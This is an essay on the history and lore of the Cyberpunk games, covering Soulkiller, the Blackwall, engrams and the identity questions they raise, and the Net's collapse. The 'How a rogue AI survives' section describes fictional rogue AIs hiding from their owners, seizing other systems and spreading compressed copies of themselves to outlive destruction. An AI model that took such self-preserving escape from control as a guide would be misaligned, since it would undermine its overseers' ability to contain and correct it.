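# The Blackwall and Rogue AIs in the Cyberpunk Games, from the Tabletop to Cyberpunk 2077

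## The Cyberpunk games and their computer network

Cyberpunk is a series of role-playing games about a future in which giant corporations have taken over much of what governments used to do, and people wire machinery into their bodies to get by. The American designer Mike Pondsmith wrote the first, a tabletop game, and his company R. Talsorian Games published it in 1988. In December 2020 the Polish studio CD Projekt Red released Cyberpunk 2077, a video game in the same setting. It had sold over 40 million copies by July 2026, so most people who know the setting probably know it from that game.

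Much of the series' invented history concerns the Net, a worldwide computer network that hackers enter and experience as a place. In the games' year 2022, programs created by Rache Bartmoss, a dead hacker, wreck the Net in an event called the DataKrash, and dangerous artificial intelligences get loose in what remains. NetWatch, the agency that polices the Net, later shuts them out of the usable part with a barrier called the Blackwall. The history also includes Soulkiller, a program that copies a person's mind into a computer and usually kills the body.

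Players can read this as a story about the failure of containment, the attempt to keep an AI from affecting the world by limiting what it can reach. They can also read it as a story about merger, in which a human mind and an AI become one being. Both readings depend on plot details that differ from game to game, because Pondsmith and his collaborators have rewritten the setting's history several times.

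### From the tabletop to Cyberpunk 2077

According to Parkin's *Cyberpunk 2025*, Pondsmith studied graphic design and psychology and came to the hobby through Dungeons & Dragons and the science-fiction game Traveller. The success of Mekton, his 1984 game about giant robots, let him found R. Talsorian. The 1988 game is set in 2013, so players now call it Cyberpunk 2013. Cyberpunk 2020 followed in 1990, moved the setting forward seven years and became the more popular of the two. Many supplements came after it, including a 1993 guide to the Net written as if by Bartmoss.

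In 1997 two adventure books under the title Firestorm began a war between the largest companies in the setting. A third book was supposed to finish the war but never appeared. Players had to wait for Cyberpunk V3.0, by Pondsmith, Lisa Pondsmith and Will Moss, which came out in 2005, or in 2006 according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk* entry. It jumped to the 2030s, to a world of splinter cultures cut off from their past by the corruption of nearly all stored data. Many players disliked it. Pyramid's *Cyberpunk V3.0* (2006) concluded that it had not been worth the wait of almost a decade.

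R. Talsorian then started again from Cyberpunk 2020. Cyberpunk RED is set in 2045, which R. Talsorian Games' *The Roleplaying Game of the Dark Future* places midway between the events of Cyberpunk 2020 and those of Cyberpunk 2077. *Cyberpunk Red Checklist* (Gray, 2025) dates the introductory box, the Jumpstart Kit, to August 2019 and the full rulebook to November 2020. James Hutt and Pondsmith's son Cody took over much of the design. Pondsmith was a consultant on the video game, which was in development over the same years, and the two games were meant to fit together.

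In Cyberpunk 2077 the player controls V, a mercenary in Night City, the Californian city where most of the series takes place. V comes to have a stolen chip, the Relic, in their head, which holds the recorded mind of a dead rock musician, Johnny Silverhand. The recorded mind is slowly overwriting V's mind. In September 2023 CD Projekt Red released an expansion, Phantom Liberty, with a new district and story.

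The change of medium affects what counts as a fact about the story. In a tabletop game, one person, the gamemaster, describes the world and plays everyone in it except the players' own characters, and dice decide uncertain outcomes. The rulebook supplies a history up to a starting date. After that, the group decides what happens, and can let Bartmoss live if it wants. In a video game, the writers script every line in advance, and the player chooses among branches that lead to a fixed set of endings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk 2077* entry counts six possible epilogues at launch.

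The video game's text is more fixed than a tabletop campaign's, but much of it is dialogue from characters who may be wrong or lying. Even the game's database entry on artificial intelligence, which the Cyberpunk Wiki reproduces, leaves room for doubt. It gives the official position that nobody goes past the Blackwall, then adds "believe what you like".

### The Net and the people who fight over it

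A netrunner is a hacker who connects to the Net through an implant in the nervous system, using a portable computer called a cyberdeck. The owners of a system defend it with ICE, short for "intrusion countermeasures electronics", a term from William Gibson's fiction. Ordinary ICE blocks or traces an intruder, while Black ICE attacks the intruder's nervous system through the implant and can injure or kill.

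In Cyberpunk 2020, a netrunner could do all this from a couch on the other side of the city. Each target system was a maze of obstacles with its own elaborate rules, and the other players had little to do while the netrunner worked through it. Pondsmith came to see this as a design fault. In AltChar's *Cyberpunk 2077 stepped away from Neuromancer Netrunning* (2019), he called the "Gibson-esque" idea of flying around a vast cyberspace the biggest problem with netrunning.

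RED removes the vast cyberspace. The DataKrash has left only separate local networks, so the netrunner has to walk into the building and plug in. *Kitbashing* (2019), from the publisher R. Talsorian Games, gives a worked example in which a netrunner named Redeye moves through an office network while her friends hold off guards in the corridor. Redeye gets three actions per round inside the network, or one in the physical world. She cracks a password, maps the system and finds a Hellhound, a piece of Black ICE, one floor down. In the next round she gives up her turn in the network to shoot a guard. When she goes down to the Hellhound's floor, it strikes first and does ten points of damage directly to her brain, which no armour protects. She destroys it with two attacks and moves on to the next password.

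The collapse of the Net is therefore convenient for the rules as well as important to the plot, because it puts the hacker in the same room as everybody else. This practical benefit is a reason not to read too much philosophy into the collapse.

The systems most worth breaking into belong to megacorporations, which have private armies and regularly use them. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki's chronology, this practice began in 2004, when a computer company and an airline fought an open war over the purchase of a third firm, and other companies concluded that war could work as a business tactic.

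Two of these companies, Arasaka and Militech, matter most here. Arasaka is a Japanese company founded in 1916. Saburo Arasaka took control of it in 1960 and immediately created a security division for covert operations. Militech is an American arms maker that took its present name in 2001. According to GameLuster's retelling, the two hired themselves out to opposite sides of a takeover fight over a submarine shipping business, which led to the Fourth Corporate War. Bartmoss died and the Net went down during that war. In 2023 a nuclear device destroyed Arasaka's towers in central Night City.

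NetWatch hunts criminal netrunners and uncontrolled AIs, but sources differ on whom it works for. TechRaptor, reporting on a 2019 demonstration of the video game, called it the government's cybercrime task force. Game Informer's *Cyberspace Is One Of Cyberpunk 2077's Greatest Mysteries* (2020) described it as providing high-grade security to corporations and also wanting to prevent "A.I. anarchy". Both may be true, since corporations do so much of the governing in this setting. But a public regulator and a contractor to Arasaka's competitors would have different reasons for building a wall.

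### When the DataKrash and the Blackwall entered the story

Neither event has happened when the early games begin. The 1988 and 1990 editions start before 2022, the year the Net fails in the fictional calendar, so players have a working Net.

The full story of the DataKrash seems to have first appeared in print in V3.0. According to Pyramid's reviewer, only Pondsmith knew how the Fourth Corporate War turned out until that book appeared, and the book opens by explaining it. Some of the story may already be in the Firestorm books of 1997. GameLuster's account covers Bartmoss's death, the virus and NetWatch's decision to shut down the Net, but it combines Firestorm and V3.0 into one narrative, so it doesn't show which details appeared first in which book.

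Parts of the story are older than V3.0. CyberGeneration, a 1993 spin-off about teenagers with strange powers, had its own version of Bartmoss. An undated fan page, *Rache Bartmoss*, reproduces what looks like that game's text. In it, Bartmoss lies frozen in a cryogenic capsule with his mind still connected to the Net, and he raids government systems for his own amusement. He has also created "Roving Autonomous Bartmoss Interface Drones", or R.A.B.I.D.S., the self-spreading programs that ruin the Net in later versions. The passage doesn't describe them ruining anything, so if the page is a faithful copy, the name was in use before the catastrophe was added to the story.

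The Blackwall came much later. In GameLuster's summary of the older story, NetWatch shuts the Net down and there is no wall. The publisher's version was still roughly the same in March 2019, when *The Maximum Mike Minute, 3/1/2019* (Gray, 2019) reported on a test session of RED run by Pondsmith. In that version, NetWatch tried to repair the damage, gave up and closed most of the nodes, though Gray warned that all of it might change before printing. R. Talsorian's article on netrunning that July also described the broken Net without mentioning a wall.

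The earliest dated use of the name appears to be in the demonstration of Cyberpunk 2077 at the E3 trade fair in June 2019. A gang leader there tells V that the digital ghost of a programmer named Alt Cunningham is beyond "the blackwall", a part of cyberspace from which, according to TechRaptor, nobody returns. The wiki's article on AI also suggests that the Blackwall originated in the video game, since it cites the RED rulebook for the hidden refuges of digitised minds in the Old Net but Cyberpunk 2077 for the Blackwall. CD Projekt Red may not have invented it, however, because the studio was working with R. Talsorian by then and either could have had the idea. Reading the wall back into Cyberpunk 2020 is a mistake, since it seems to have been added to the story about thirty years after the first edition.

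Smaller details also differ between editions and sources. In the 1988 timeline that Parkin quotes, one in six Americans is homeless by 1996, while the figure in the wiki's current timeline is one in four. The second edition changed its history to account for German reunification, which had made the first edition's version out of date. According to the wiki, the Fourth Corporate War began in 2021 and became official in 2022, while GameLuster gives 2022 as its start.

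R. Talsorian now treats V3.0 as an alternate timeline, but RED kept many of its events, including the crash of the Net and the bomb in Night City. A statement from V3.0 may or may not hold in the world of Cyberpunk 2077, so each one has to be checked against the later works. Where they conflict, the publisher and the studio currently endorse the versions in RED and Cyberpunk 2077.

### Two novels behind the games

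Critics usually place the early games beside two novels, Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) and Walter Jon Williams's *Hardwired* (1986), and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction names both. The games clearly resemble *Neuromancer*, in which an international force, the Turing police, keeps artificial intelligences within limits. Its agents arrest the hero, a hacker called Case, for helping an AI named Wintermute break its restrictions, and Wintermute kills the agents. Case works with a recording of his dead mentor, McCoy Pauley, which can talk and hack, knows that it is a recording, and wants Case to erase it when the job is over. At the end, Wintermute merges with a second AI, called Neuromancer.

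NetWatch, the stored minds of Cyberpunk 2077 and the possibility of merger all have counterparts in Gibson's Neuromancer, though some are only loosely similar. The Turing police control each machine separately, and Pauley tells Case that every AI is built with a means of destroying it attached. The Blackwall instead closes off a region of the network. Both parties to Gibson's merger are machines, whereas the endings of Cyberpunk 2077 that could be called mergers involve a human being.

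It is uncertain how much of this Pondsmith took from Gibson. In the R. Talsorian Games post *Standing in the Shadow of Gibson* (2013), he wrote that he had not read any Gibson when he began work on the game. His main influences were the film *Blade Runner* and *Hardwired*, and Williams, one of the game's early playtesters, told him to read *Neuromancer*. The game later took at least the word ICE from Gibson. The Blackwall, which first appeared in 2019, could owe him a good deal. Pondsmith does not trace any plot device to either novel in his post, so the case for influence rests on resemblance and on who had read whose work by the time each idea appeared.

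That case is better for *Hardwired*. Williams helped test the game, and in 1989 he wrote a supplement for it that turned the world of his novel into a playable setting. In the novel, a man named Reno dies and survives as data in the computer network, and a program called Black Mind can write one person's mind over another's. *Neuromancer* has a recorded mind, but nothing quite like a recording that takes over somebody else's living brain, which is what the Relic is doing to V.

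## Soulkiller and Alt Cunningham

The recording in V's head exists because of a program that Alt Cunningham, a netrunner in Night City, wrote some time before 2013. The program could copy a person's mind into a computer. Cunningham was Johnny Silverhand's girlfriend and worked for a company called ITS, which turned the program into a weapon, Soulkiller. Arasaka later kidnapped her to get its own version.

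According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, few netrunners in the setting can both use software and write new kinds of it, and ITS hired Alt away because she could. The Cyberpunk 2020 rulebook gives her a 10 in Intelligence and a 10 in Interface, the netrunner's special skill, which is about as high as a human character can score. Before ITS hired her, she and Rache Bartmoss had worked the Pacifica region of the Net together, and she later said her best memories of netrunning were from that time.

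### From a way out of the body to a prison

According to the Cyberpunk RED rulebook (Pondsmith, Hutt and colleagues, 2020), Alt wanted a way to store artificial personalities, so she designed a storage matrix, a structure in computer memory that could hold one. She then found that the matrix could also hold the mind of a living person. The program could move that mind from the computer to the body and back again, which to Alt amounted to immortality. The Cyberpunk Wiki puts more emphasis on travel, since a user's mind could explore the Net without the body. In both accounts, the program transferred minds without imprisoning them.

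ITS built Soulkiller from the first half of the process and dropped the second. Alt did not know how to stop the company. Soulkiller defended a computer system against intruders, much as Black ICE does. When a netrunner broke in, the program followed the connection back to the intruder's brain, tore out the mind and rebuilt it in frozen storage inside the company's mainframe, where it stayed. By 2013, people in Night City described Soulkiller as possibly the closest thing to hell on Earth.

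That version could not move from its part of a system and needed a very large computer. Arasaka wanted a Soulkiller that could travel through the Net by itself and find people the company disliked. A roaming program needs routines for navigation and for making decisions, and Soulkiller already used so much memory that adding them would overload any normal machine.

It is unclear whether Alt solved this in 2013. According to Gamepressure, the program still couldn't move when she got stuck on the server with it. The story of that night doesn't settle the point, because everyone Soulkiller attacks in it has already plugged into the same mainframe, so the program doesn't have to move.

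Within ten years, though, Arasaka had a weapon it could use widely. In the war history by Pondsmith and colleagues, the company uses Soulkiller to wipe out the best minds at a rival firm, Adrek Robotics. Militech fears the program enough to start killing Arasaka's netrunners early in the war, and Bartmoss leads some of the attacks.

### "Never Fade Away"

The kidnapping story is called "Never Fade Away". According to Cyberpunk Wiki's *Never Fade Away*, it was a playable adventure in the 1988 and 1990 editions, and it takes place on 15 and 16 April 2013. Those dates come from Countdown to the Dark Future, a much later series of posts by R. Talsorian. Cyberpunk RED prints the story as its opening chapter, and Cyberpunk 2077 has a mission of the same name. The RED text is as follows.

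Silverhand and Alt leave a club called the Hammer around midnight, after one of his concerts. Three men in gang colours approach with a bottle of tequila, cut Silverhand open and abduct Alt. A journalist named Thompson gets him to a hospital. Thompson has been following Alt because he expected Arasaka to come for her, and he explains that the attackers were professionals. Silverhand was supposed to die in what would look like a gang killing, and Alt's body would turn up in an alley about a week later. Silverhand had not known that Alt wrote Soulkiller. He hires two mercenaries, his former lover Rogue and her partner Santiago, to help get her back.

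Alt wakes up in front of an Arasaka executive called Toshiro and his bodyguard, Akira. At first she is relieved, because companies in this world often kidnap each other's staff and she expects to settle into the new job within a week. Then Toshiro asks about Soulkiller. Arasaka connects her to its mainframe, where three of its netrunners watch her rebuild the program from memory and notes. She can see that Arasaka will torture or kill her if she refuses, and will put her into the program if she finishes it.

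So Alt hides a requirement in the code that the finished program obey a Controller. She gets this past her three watchers and makes herself the Controller. She starts to give the program instructions, but the scene ends before the reader learns what they are.

Meanwhile Silverhand puts on a free concert in the park opposite Arasaka's building, and six thousand people come. A nervous guard opens fire, the crowd storms the lobby, and Silverhand, Rogue and Thompson go up through the lift shafts under cover of the riot. Toshiro decides that Arasaka has what it needs. Without Alt's body there will be no evidence of the kidnapping. Akira holds her down while Toshiro gives the command to run the program.

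Soulkiller takes Alt's mind out of her body, but inside the mainframe it follows her orders. She turns it on the three netrunners and pulls the system's access codes from their leader's mind. She uses them to move twenty million dollars into an account in her own name, kill Akira with the room's laser defences and train the lasers on Toshiro. Then she prepares to return to her body, as her original program would have allowed. As she does, Rogue sets off five pounds of explosive in the lift shaft to get the team into the room. Toshiro throws himself to the floor, knocks over the cyberdeck and breaks Alt's connection. Silverhand finds her body with a weak pulse and decides that she is gone. He shoots Toshiro and picks up her body, unable to hear her screaming at him from inside the machine.

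Alt's own escape was working until the rescue party arrived. The 1988 version, which is for four players, gives the referee a way to save her by reconnecting her to the machine. The Cyberpunk Wiki considers that ending non-canon.

Other versions differ on who cut her off. In RED, Toshiro does it by accident. In the Cyberpunk Wiki's biography of Alt, the executive disconnects her mind from her body after the explosion, and Silverhand then disconnects her from the mainframe, which kills her. In Cyberpunk 2077, Alt herself attributes it to Silverhand, who unplugged her body while she was still in the Net, which gives him much more reason to feel guilty.

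The executive's name also changes. He seems to have been Toshiro Arasaka, presumably a member of the family, in 1988 and just Toshiro in 1990. The biography calls him Toshiro Harada, but Harada in the RED text is a security officer whose jacket Silverhand steals. Another discrepancy affects the later plot. In the Cyberpunk Wiki's summary of the adventure, Alt wipes Soulkiller's code before the explosion. She doesn't do this in RED, and Arasaka later has a second and third version, so either the company kept a copy or the wipe failed.

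### The second rescue and the refuge in Hong Kong

Soon afterwards, Alt's digital self contacts Silverhand, tells him that she is in Arasaka Tower and asks him not to come for her. She spends most of the next decade in Arasaka's computers.

She next plays a large part in the two Firestorm books of 1997, which the Cyberpunk Wiki cites by page. In *Stormfront*, Militech asks her in 2021 to help destroy Soulkiller 2.0. She agrees, for revenge on Arasaka, and talks Bartmoss into joining. In *Shockwave*, Arasaka catches her and makes her write Soulkiller 3.0. This is the second time the company has forced her to build the program, and she is already one of Soulkiller's victims.

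*Shockwave* also contains a second attempt to rescue Alt, which RED retells as "The Fall of the Towers". Militech attacks Arasaka's towers in Night City, and Silverhand leads one of the teams. A netrunner called Spider Murphy finds Alt in the system, tells her that Bartmoss is dead and downloads her into a portable memory store. Murphy also releases a virus to erase every electronic trace of Soulkiller. Then Adam Smasher, an Arasaka fighter whose body is almost entirely machine, arrives with two squads of troops.

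Murphy has no time to check whether there is space for her friend anywhere else. She breaks Alt into parts and throws them into the Net, each tagged so that she might find them again and put Alt back together. A little later she sees that gunfire has wrecked the memory store.

Smasher kills Silverhand in the same fight. As Silverhand lies dying, Murphy pushes a data slug that Alt gave her long before into the back of his skull. The RED scene doesn't explain the slug, but in the Cyberpunk Wiki's account of *Shockwave*, Alt gives Murphy a piece of Soulkiller to use if she needs it, so Murphy is most likely copying him.

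The account is different in Cyberpunk 2077. Silverhand remembers carrying out the bomb attack on the tower himself, after which Arasaka captures him and runs Soulkiller on him. The player sees these events only through the engram's memories, so this may be the new official history or a version that flatters Silverhand. If the memories flatter him, they are not a faithful record of his life, which is a problem for the view that memory is what makes the engram Silverhand.

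In the RED rulebook, the bomb goes off on the 120th floor, in the apartment bunker of Saburo's elder son Kei, where the company has its Soulkiller laboratory. It was meant to destroy the Reliquary Database Project so that no competitor could use it. The project's name suggests that the designers were preparing for the video game's "Relic", though the similarity is the only evidence. The chapter with the rescue is dated 2022, but the history section of the same book puts the explosion on 20 August 2023.

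Arasaka and Militech had also released engineered plagues in enemy ports during the war, and Hong Kong lost its population. Its computer network remained, unused. Cyberpunk Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, relying on one of R. Talsorian's Countdown posts, says Alt turned that network into the Ghost World, where AIs of every kind could live among their own. The wiki's biography of Alt describes it more narrowly as a haven for other victims of Soulkiller. Earlier rumours had put the haven on a server in Night City or somewhere in northern Canada.

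According to Pondsmith and colleagues, uploaded minds have also taken refuge around abandoned mainframes and in the systems of emptied cities along the Asian coast, and Alt is rumoured to have founded several of these "ghost towns". Most of the residents want a safe place to live and to be left alone. In Cyberpunk 2077, however, Silverhand says Alt built a "Ghost City" for a company, Kang Tao. If he means the Hong Kong refuge, the company may have commissioned it.

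By 2045, Alt's scattered parts have somehow come back together enough for her to act as a diplomat. She and her ghosts mediate between NetWatch and the largest AIs in the Old Net in the secret work that leads to the Blackwall.

### Engrams, Mikoshi and the Relic

RED usually calls an uploaded person a "ghost". The formal term is Soulkilled Pseudo Intellect, which the rulebook classes as a type of AI. Cyberpunk 2077 uses "engram" for a mind stored as data. The word already appears in RED's text of "Never Fade Away", where Alt's matrix can hold "living engrams", but the video game made it the standard term.

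By 2077 Arasaka, under Saburo Arasaka's direction, sells the richest people in the world a service called Secure Your Soul, according to the Cyberpunk Wiki article of the same name. A modified version of Soulkiller makes a digital copy of the client's mind. Arasaka keeps the copy in Mikoshi, its store of engrams, and the living can talk to it after the client dies. The main access point to Mikoshi is directly beneath Arasaka Tower, according to TV Tropes. Saburo is a client himself, and the others include politicians, religious leaders, celebrities and executives from other companies.

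An Arasaka subsidiary specialises in extracting data from the engrams of important clients, and its managers consider it vital that the clients never find out. A regional director of Petrochem, an oil and fuel company, is on the list of upcoming clients. His engram would presumably contain whatever he knows about the company's business.

The Cyberpunk Wiki also has notes on nine procedures, for clients numbered 210 to 218. Seven produce a successful copy, though one of these clients suffers a brain injury because of faulty equipment. Of the other two, one dies, possibly of heart failure, and one yields an engram with "anomalies", which Arasaka quarantines. The notes present injury and death as mishaps, so copying evidently no longer kills clients routinely. Client 215, Lucas von Gamroth, was copied twice. Arasaka deleted the first engram, which had anomalies, and the second was a success.

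Secure Your Soul cannot return a mind to a body, although Alt's program could in 2013. Pondsmith and colleagues write that by 2045 Saburo's daughter Hanako, a skilled netrunner, is working on a revised Soulkiller that could move a mind into a cloned body, and that she alone at Arasaka has grasped the true meaning of Alt's work. In 2077 the engineer Anders Hellman is secretly developing a further version that uses the Relic, a chip that carries an engram into a new host. The aim is a kind of immortality, as it was for Alt, but Arasaka's chip can put people in somebody else's body, whereas her program returned them to their own.

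V becomes a host by accident. V puts the chip into a socket in their head during a robbery, and the fixer who arranged the robbery shoots V shortly afterwards. In the mission "Playing for Time", V's doctor explains that the chip has revived V and is now rebuilding V's brain to suit Silverhand, and that nobody can safely remove the chip.

### Whether the copy is the person

V and Silverhand need help from Alt Cunningham, who wrote Soulkiller, and in the mission "Transmission" they meet her beyond the Blackwall. She tells them that she is only an image of Alt, not Alt herself. In a line quoted by the Cyberpunk Wiki, she says "I use her engramatic data", describing Alt's memories as another person's data.

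This departs from the tabletop games, which mostly assume that the digital mind is the same person. In "Never Fade Away" the narration stays with Alt as Soulkiller pulls her out of her body, and the "she" floating among the stars in the next scene is plainly the same woman who lay on the couch. Ten years later Murphy thinks of the mind in the memory store as her friend. The RED rulebook defines ghosts as AIs that were originally people.

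Even Cyberpunk 2077 is inconsistent about whether Alt is still the same person. In the game's database entry, she escaped into cyberspace, and existence beyond the Blackwall has severely altered her. She is now more like a rogue AI than a human, but the entry still treats her bond with Silverhand as a link to her own past life. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction instead calls her a rogue AI "patterned after Silverhand's dead girlfriend".

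An engram can be seen as only a copy because Soulkiller reads a brain and writes what it finds into a computer. Alt's brain stayed in her body, which died in 2013, and nothing in the mainframe was ever part of it. On this view, Alt is dead, as her memorial niche in Night City's columbarium indicates. A very good copy would mistakenly believe that it was Alt, but on this view the one beyond the Blackwall has realized that it isn't.

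Many philosophers instead hold that a person continues to exist as long as their memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the best-known discussion of this view, describes a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers the traveller's life and carries on with it. If that is enough for the traveller to survive, then Alt also survived the loss of her body, because she kept her plans and grudges and was acting on them within moments.

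Parfit saw that copying creates a problem for this view. Suppose the machine leaves the original traveller alive on Earth. There are now two people with the same past, and they can't both be the original, since they are different people. The problem hardly arises in 2013, because Soulkiller leaves one functioning mind where there was one before, and it is natural to say that the mind has moved. That description doesn't work for Secure Your Soul, because a client who goes home after the procedure has clearly not moved into Mikoshi. And if von Gamroth went home, it would be strange to tell him that he had died when Arasaka deleted his first engram.

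Parfit responded that people should care about psychological continuity rather than identity, and a person can have that continuity with two successors as well as with one. On this account, von Gamroth's engram isn't von Gamroth while he is still alive, but it may give him most of what he wanted from survival. That might not satisfy a customer who paid to live forever.

Alt's denial is weaker evidence for the copy view than it first appears. By the time V meets her, she has existed as data for 64 years, and Murphy once took her apart. Parfit allowed the connections between earlier and later selves to weaken gradually, so the engram of 2013 could have been Alt in every way that matters, while the being of 2077 has too little left of her to use the name. In that case, she is describing how six decades in the Net changed her, which leaves open what happened on the night she was copied. We also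 have only her word for it, and Silverhand, who is an engram too, generally talks as though he were Silverhand.

However, her own explanation does go back to that night. In the Cyberpunk Wiki's paraphrase, when Silverhand unplugged her body, her consciousness split from the engram and died with her body, while her mind remained in the Net. She adds that the engram held on to the image of Alt to avoid going insane, since Mikoshi did not yet exist to protect it. This is hard to interpret. If consciousness depends on a living brain, then the engram is a machine that talks like Alt but has no experiences, and such a machine shouldn't have to worry about its sanity. The writers may have meant something precise by "consciousness", or they may have wanted a sad way of telling Silverhand that she is gone.

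Which view is right matters to V because Alt offers to use Soulkiller to make an engram of V and write it over Silverhand's in V's body. Alt was trying to return to her own body in the same way when the lift shaft exploded. If continuity is enough, V goes away for a moment and comes back. If an engram is only a copy, V dies in the procedure, and someone else wakes up with V's memories and no way of telling the difference.

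Lay's *Cyberpunk 2077 as Philosophy* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on popular culture, treats these worries about identity as secondary. Lay, a philosopher at Young Harris College in Georgia, argues that the real danger in the game's world is how easily companies exploit technological enhancement to keep control of society. Lay accepts that the game also takes seriously the threat enhancement poses to identity and to an authentic human life. Lay reads the game as mostly advising against violent revolution and as recommending that people turn from self-interested consumption to spiritual health and to one another, a message Lay connects with Buddhism and with the philosophers Simone Weil and Martin Buber.

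Secure Your Soul is good evidence for Lay's main claim. Alt invented a way for people to leave their bodies and return, and two companies in turn made it into a prison. The second, Arasaka, now charges clients to be stored there. The identity question still matters because it determines what those clients are losing. If the engram is the client, Arasaka is holding the client captive and secretly going through their mind. If it is only a copy, the client has died like anybody else and left the company a record of everything they knew.

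## Rogue AIs and the DataKrash

The tabletop books count people uploaded by Soulkiller as one kind of artificial intelligence. Most other kinds were never human. Many work for companies or governments, and before the DataKrash a rogue AI was usually one that had left its owner. Cyberpunk 2077 uses the term for something worse, and the two meanings lead to different accounts of what the DataKrash did.

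### The kinds of AI

The main list of AI types comes from *Rache Bartmoss' Guide to the Net*, which David Ackerman wrote in 1993 in Bartmoss's voice. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki's summary, the simplest AIs are dedicated heuristic controllers, which do one job and have limited self-awareness. Symbolic analysis AIs imitate human thinking and give good advice, so people mostly use them as secretaries and online assistants. The wiki puts uploaded humans under this heading but also lists them as a separate kind, probably because it combines the 1993 book with RED. According to Pondsmith and colleagues, nobody can otherwise tell uploaded humans from symbolic analysis AIs.

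By 2020 in the setting, people trusted AIs to keep outsiders from interfering in virtual classrooms and to assist the five justices of the US Supreme Court.

Some AIs arise by accident. The books call them Critical Pathway Plateau AIs. In the older explanation, a computer made of holographic crystal can recognise data across the whole system once it has enough links between its processors, and a mind may then form. The first, Mark I, appeared in 2013 in a military simulator at the company Microtech. Stephen Law took the credit, though it was pure luck. In RED's simpler explanation, a company tries to write a very complex program and accidentally writes a sapient one. Since nobody planned its personality, it may resemble an ordinary person or be completely alien. NetWatch and the media use the word "rogue" mostly for AIs of this kind.

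Transcendental Sentience AIs supposedly arise from the Net itself. In 2014, a set of programs called the Ihara-Grubb transformations redesigned the Net so that everyone who visits the same place sees the same thing. In theory, the huge operating systems that run whole regions of the redesigned Net can become conscious. Such a mind might know of nothing outside its own data, in which case it would mistake a visiting netrunner for one of its own subroutines, perhaps one it should delete.

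Bartmoss went further, arguing that most regions of the Net had already become minds of this kind and claiming to have communicated with them. He believed they were the Net itself rather than its operators. The wiki lists seven by name, including Akira in Japan and the Duchess in the USSR. His friend Spider Murphy did not believe it and pointed out that most programmers and AI psychoanalysts dismissed the idea. Murphy knew the Net firsthand. The Cyberpunk Wiki's *Spider Murphy* quotes a passage from the Cyberpunk 2020 rulebook in which she recalls that her first break-in left a man with half his forebrain burned out.

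These AIs are described as knowing of nothing outside themselves. Such a mind could hardly hold a conversation, so what Bartmoss took for replies may have been the ordinary behaviour of a very large system. On the other hand, he admitted finding no such mind in the region called Orbitsville, and said that this scared him. If he had been imagining minds everywhere, he would probably have imagined one there too.

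RED mostly supports his view. It says that most people in 2045 doubt that these AIs exist, but that Alt Cunningham and her ghosts mediate with them for NetWatch. Since the book also says that conventional communication with them isn't really possible, the ghosts must have some other way of reaching them.

### How a rogue AI survives

An AI that leaves its owner needs a computer to run on, and before the DataKrash nearly every computer belonged to somebody. A rogue AI could stay for a while in the Net's relay stations and minor processors, but anyone hunting it had a good chance of finding it there. To stay longer, it had to get into a more powerful computer.

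According to the wiki, some rogue AIs struck a bargain with another AI to sublet part of its space. Others moved into a system without a mind and did that system's work, so the owner saw nothing unusual. A more violent AI could invade another AI's machine, kill that AI and stay.

An AI close to destruction could "spore" by copying its highest functions into a small compressed file with a simple search program at the front. It then sent many copies of the file out through the Net. The search program, which was not conscious, looked for suitable hardware, where the file unpacked itself. If two files found hardware, there would be two AIs with the same past, a problem Parfit raised about copying people. Neither would be quite the same as its parent, because the file left out the lower functions.

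RED adds that rogue AIs will steal storage and bandwidth, and even kill people to get them. But the rogue AIs of the early books are mostly fugitives who depend on going unnoticed in a Net that humans maintain. The DataKrash let them move freely through what remained of the Net, and they could use the computers in whole cities that the war had emptied.

### Rache Bartmoss and his reasons

According to Screen Rant, Bartmoss, the man responsible for the DataKrash, was born in 1992, began netrunning at four and was writing software for companies within a few years. He hated all of these companies, and would break an employer's rules, erase the record and move on to the next job. At a firm called CCI Development he wrote the Demon programs, which could attack every device on a network at once, and they made him rich before he was twenty. He met Murphy at seventeen, and the two of them and a couple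 of friends killed NetWatch agents for fun.

Later he moved into an apartment block in Night City's Combat Zone. He got the tenants who had no neural implants to leave and arranged for corporate employees to replace them. Then he installed a program on the newcomers' cyberdecks that controlled their thoughts, feelings and actions, and used them as bodyguards without their knowledge.

This makes Bartmoss's stated reasons for attacking the Net a little hard to accept. He gives them in a letter in Cyberpunk 2077, which appears in a text headed *Chapter I* with an introduction by Maria Jimenez, a writer within the game. Bartmoss writes that the Net was supposed to give a voice to people without one and knowledge to anyone who wanted it. Instead, he says, companies shaped it to suit themselves, and it robbed people of their privacy and free will. He compares the Net to ice, which is hard but brittle,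 and promises that one good blow will shatter it.

The letter suggests that he meant to destroy the Net. According to the game's database entry on AI, he had the narrower aim of breaking into the companies' data fortresses and making their contents public. Screen Rant agrees and calls the corruption of the data unintended. In RED, the R.A.B.I.D.S. are a last insult to his corporate enemies, and the book doesn't address whether he wanted to free any information.

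These explanations could be compatible, since a man who thought the Net was beyond saving might both publish everyone's secrets and break it. But a virus that erases and rewrites data at random is a very bad way to publish it, and he was such a good programmer that this is hard to dismiss as a mistake. The letter may also be a fake. Jimenez presents it as a suppressed document more than fifty years after the event, and she is trying to persuade her readers to reconsider him.

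### How the Net came down

RED gives the most detailed account, which begins eight years before anyone noticed a problem. Manny Ihara was one of the programmers behind the Ihara-Grubb transformations. Bartmoss knew something of Ihara's tastes, so he set up a backdoor on Ihara's computer disguised as a pornographic animation file. Some months later, in 2014, he used the backdoor to put his virus into the code that was about to redesign the Net.

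The changeover took about ten hours. Most people disconnected while it happened, but Bartmoss stayed connected and later wrote that it had been incredible to watch. Screen Rant says that his heart stopped for ten seconds during the change and his life-support machines restarted it.

Bartmoss's virus came with the software that every computer needed to use the Net. It did not have to spread from one computer to another like an ordinary virus, so people had less chance to stop it. Pondsmith and colleagues compare it to a virus coded into every copy of Windows. If Bartmoss was right about the conscious regions, he had also hidden it in the code that their minds came from.

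The virus did nothing until 2022, when a corporate team killed Bartmoss. Moments later, an Arasaka strike from orbit flattened his apartment block. His dead man's switch, designed to act if he was no longer there to stop it, set off the virus two weeks later.

At first the virus caused only small faults, such as a missing file or an altered line of code. Then it began to move, erase and rewrite data everywhere. Companies and governments could no longer keep reliable records or track their own money, and the United States government went from solvent to bankrupt in minutes. Infocomp, which traded in information, did not survive. Saburo Arasaka saw that clean records would be valuable and began to collect uninfected data in his company's Night City towers, which gave his enemies another reason to attack the towers in 2023.

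RED says that 78.2 per cent of the Net was infected. If every machine already had the virus, this figure may instead be the share on which the virus had started working.

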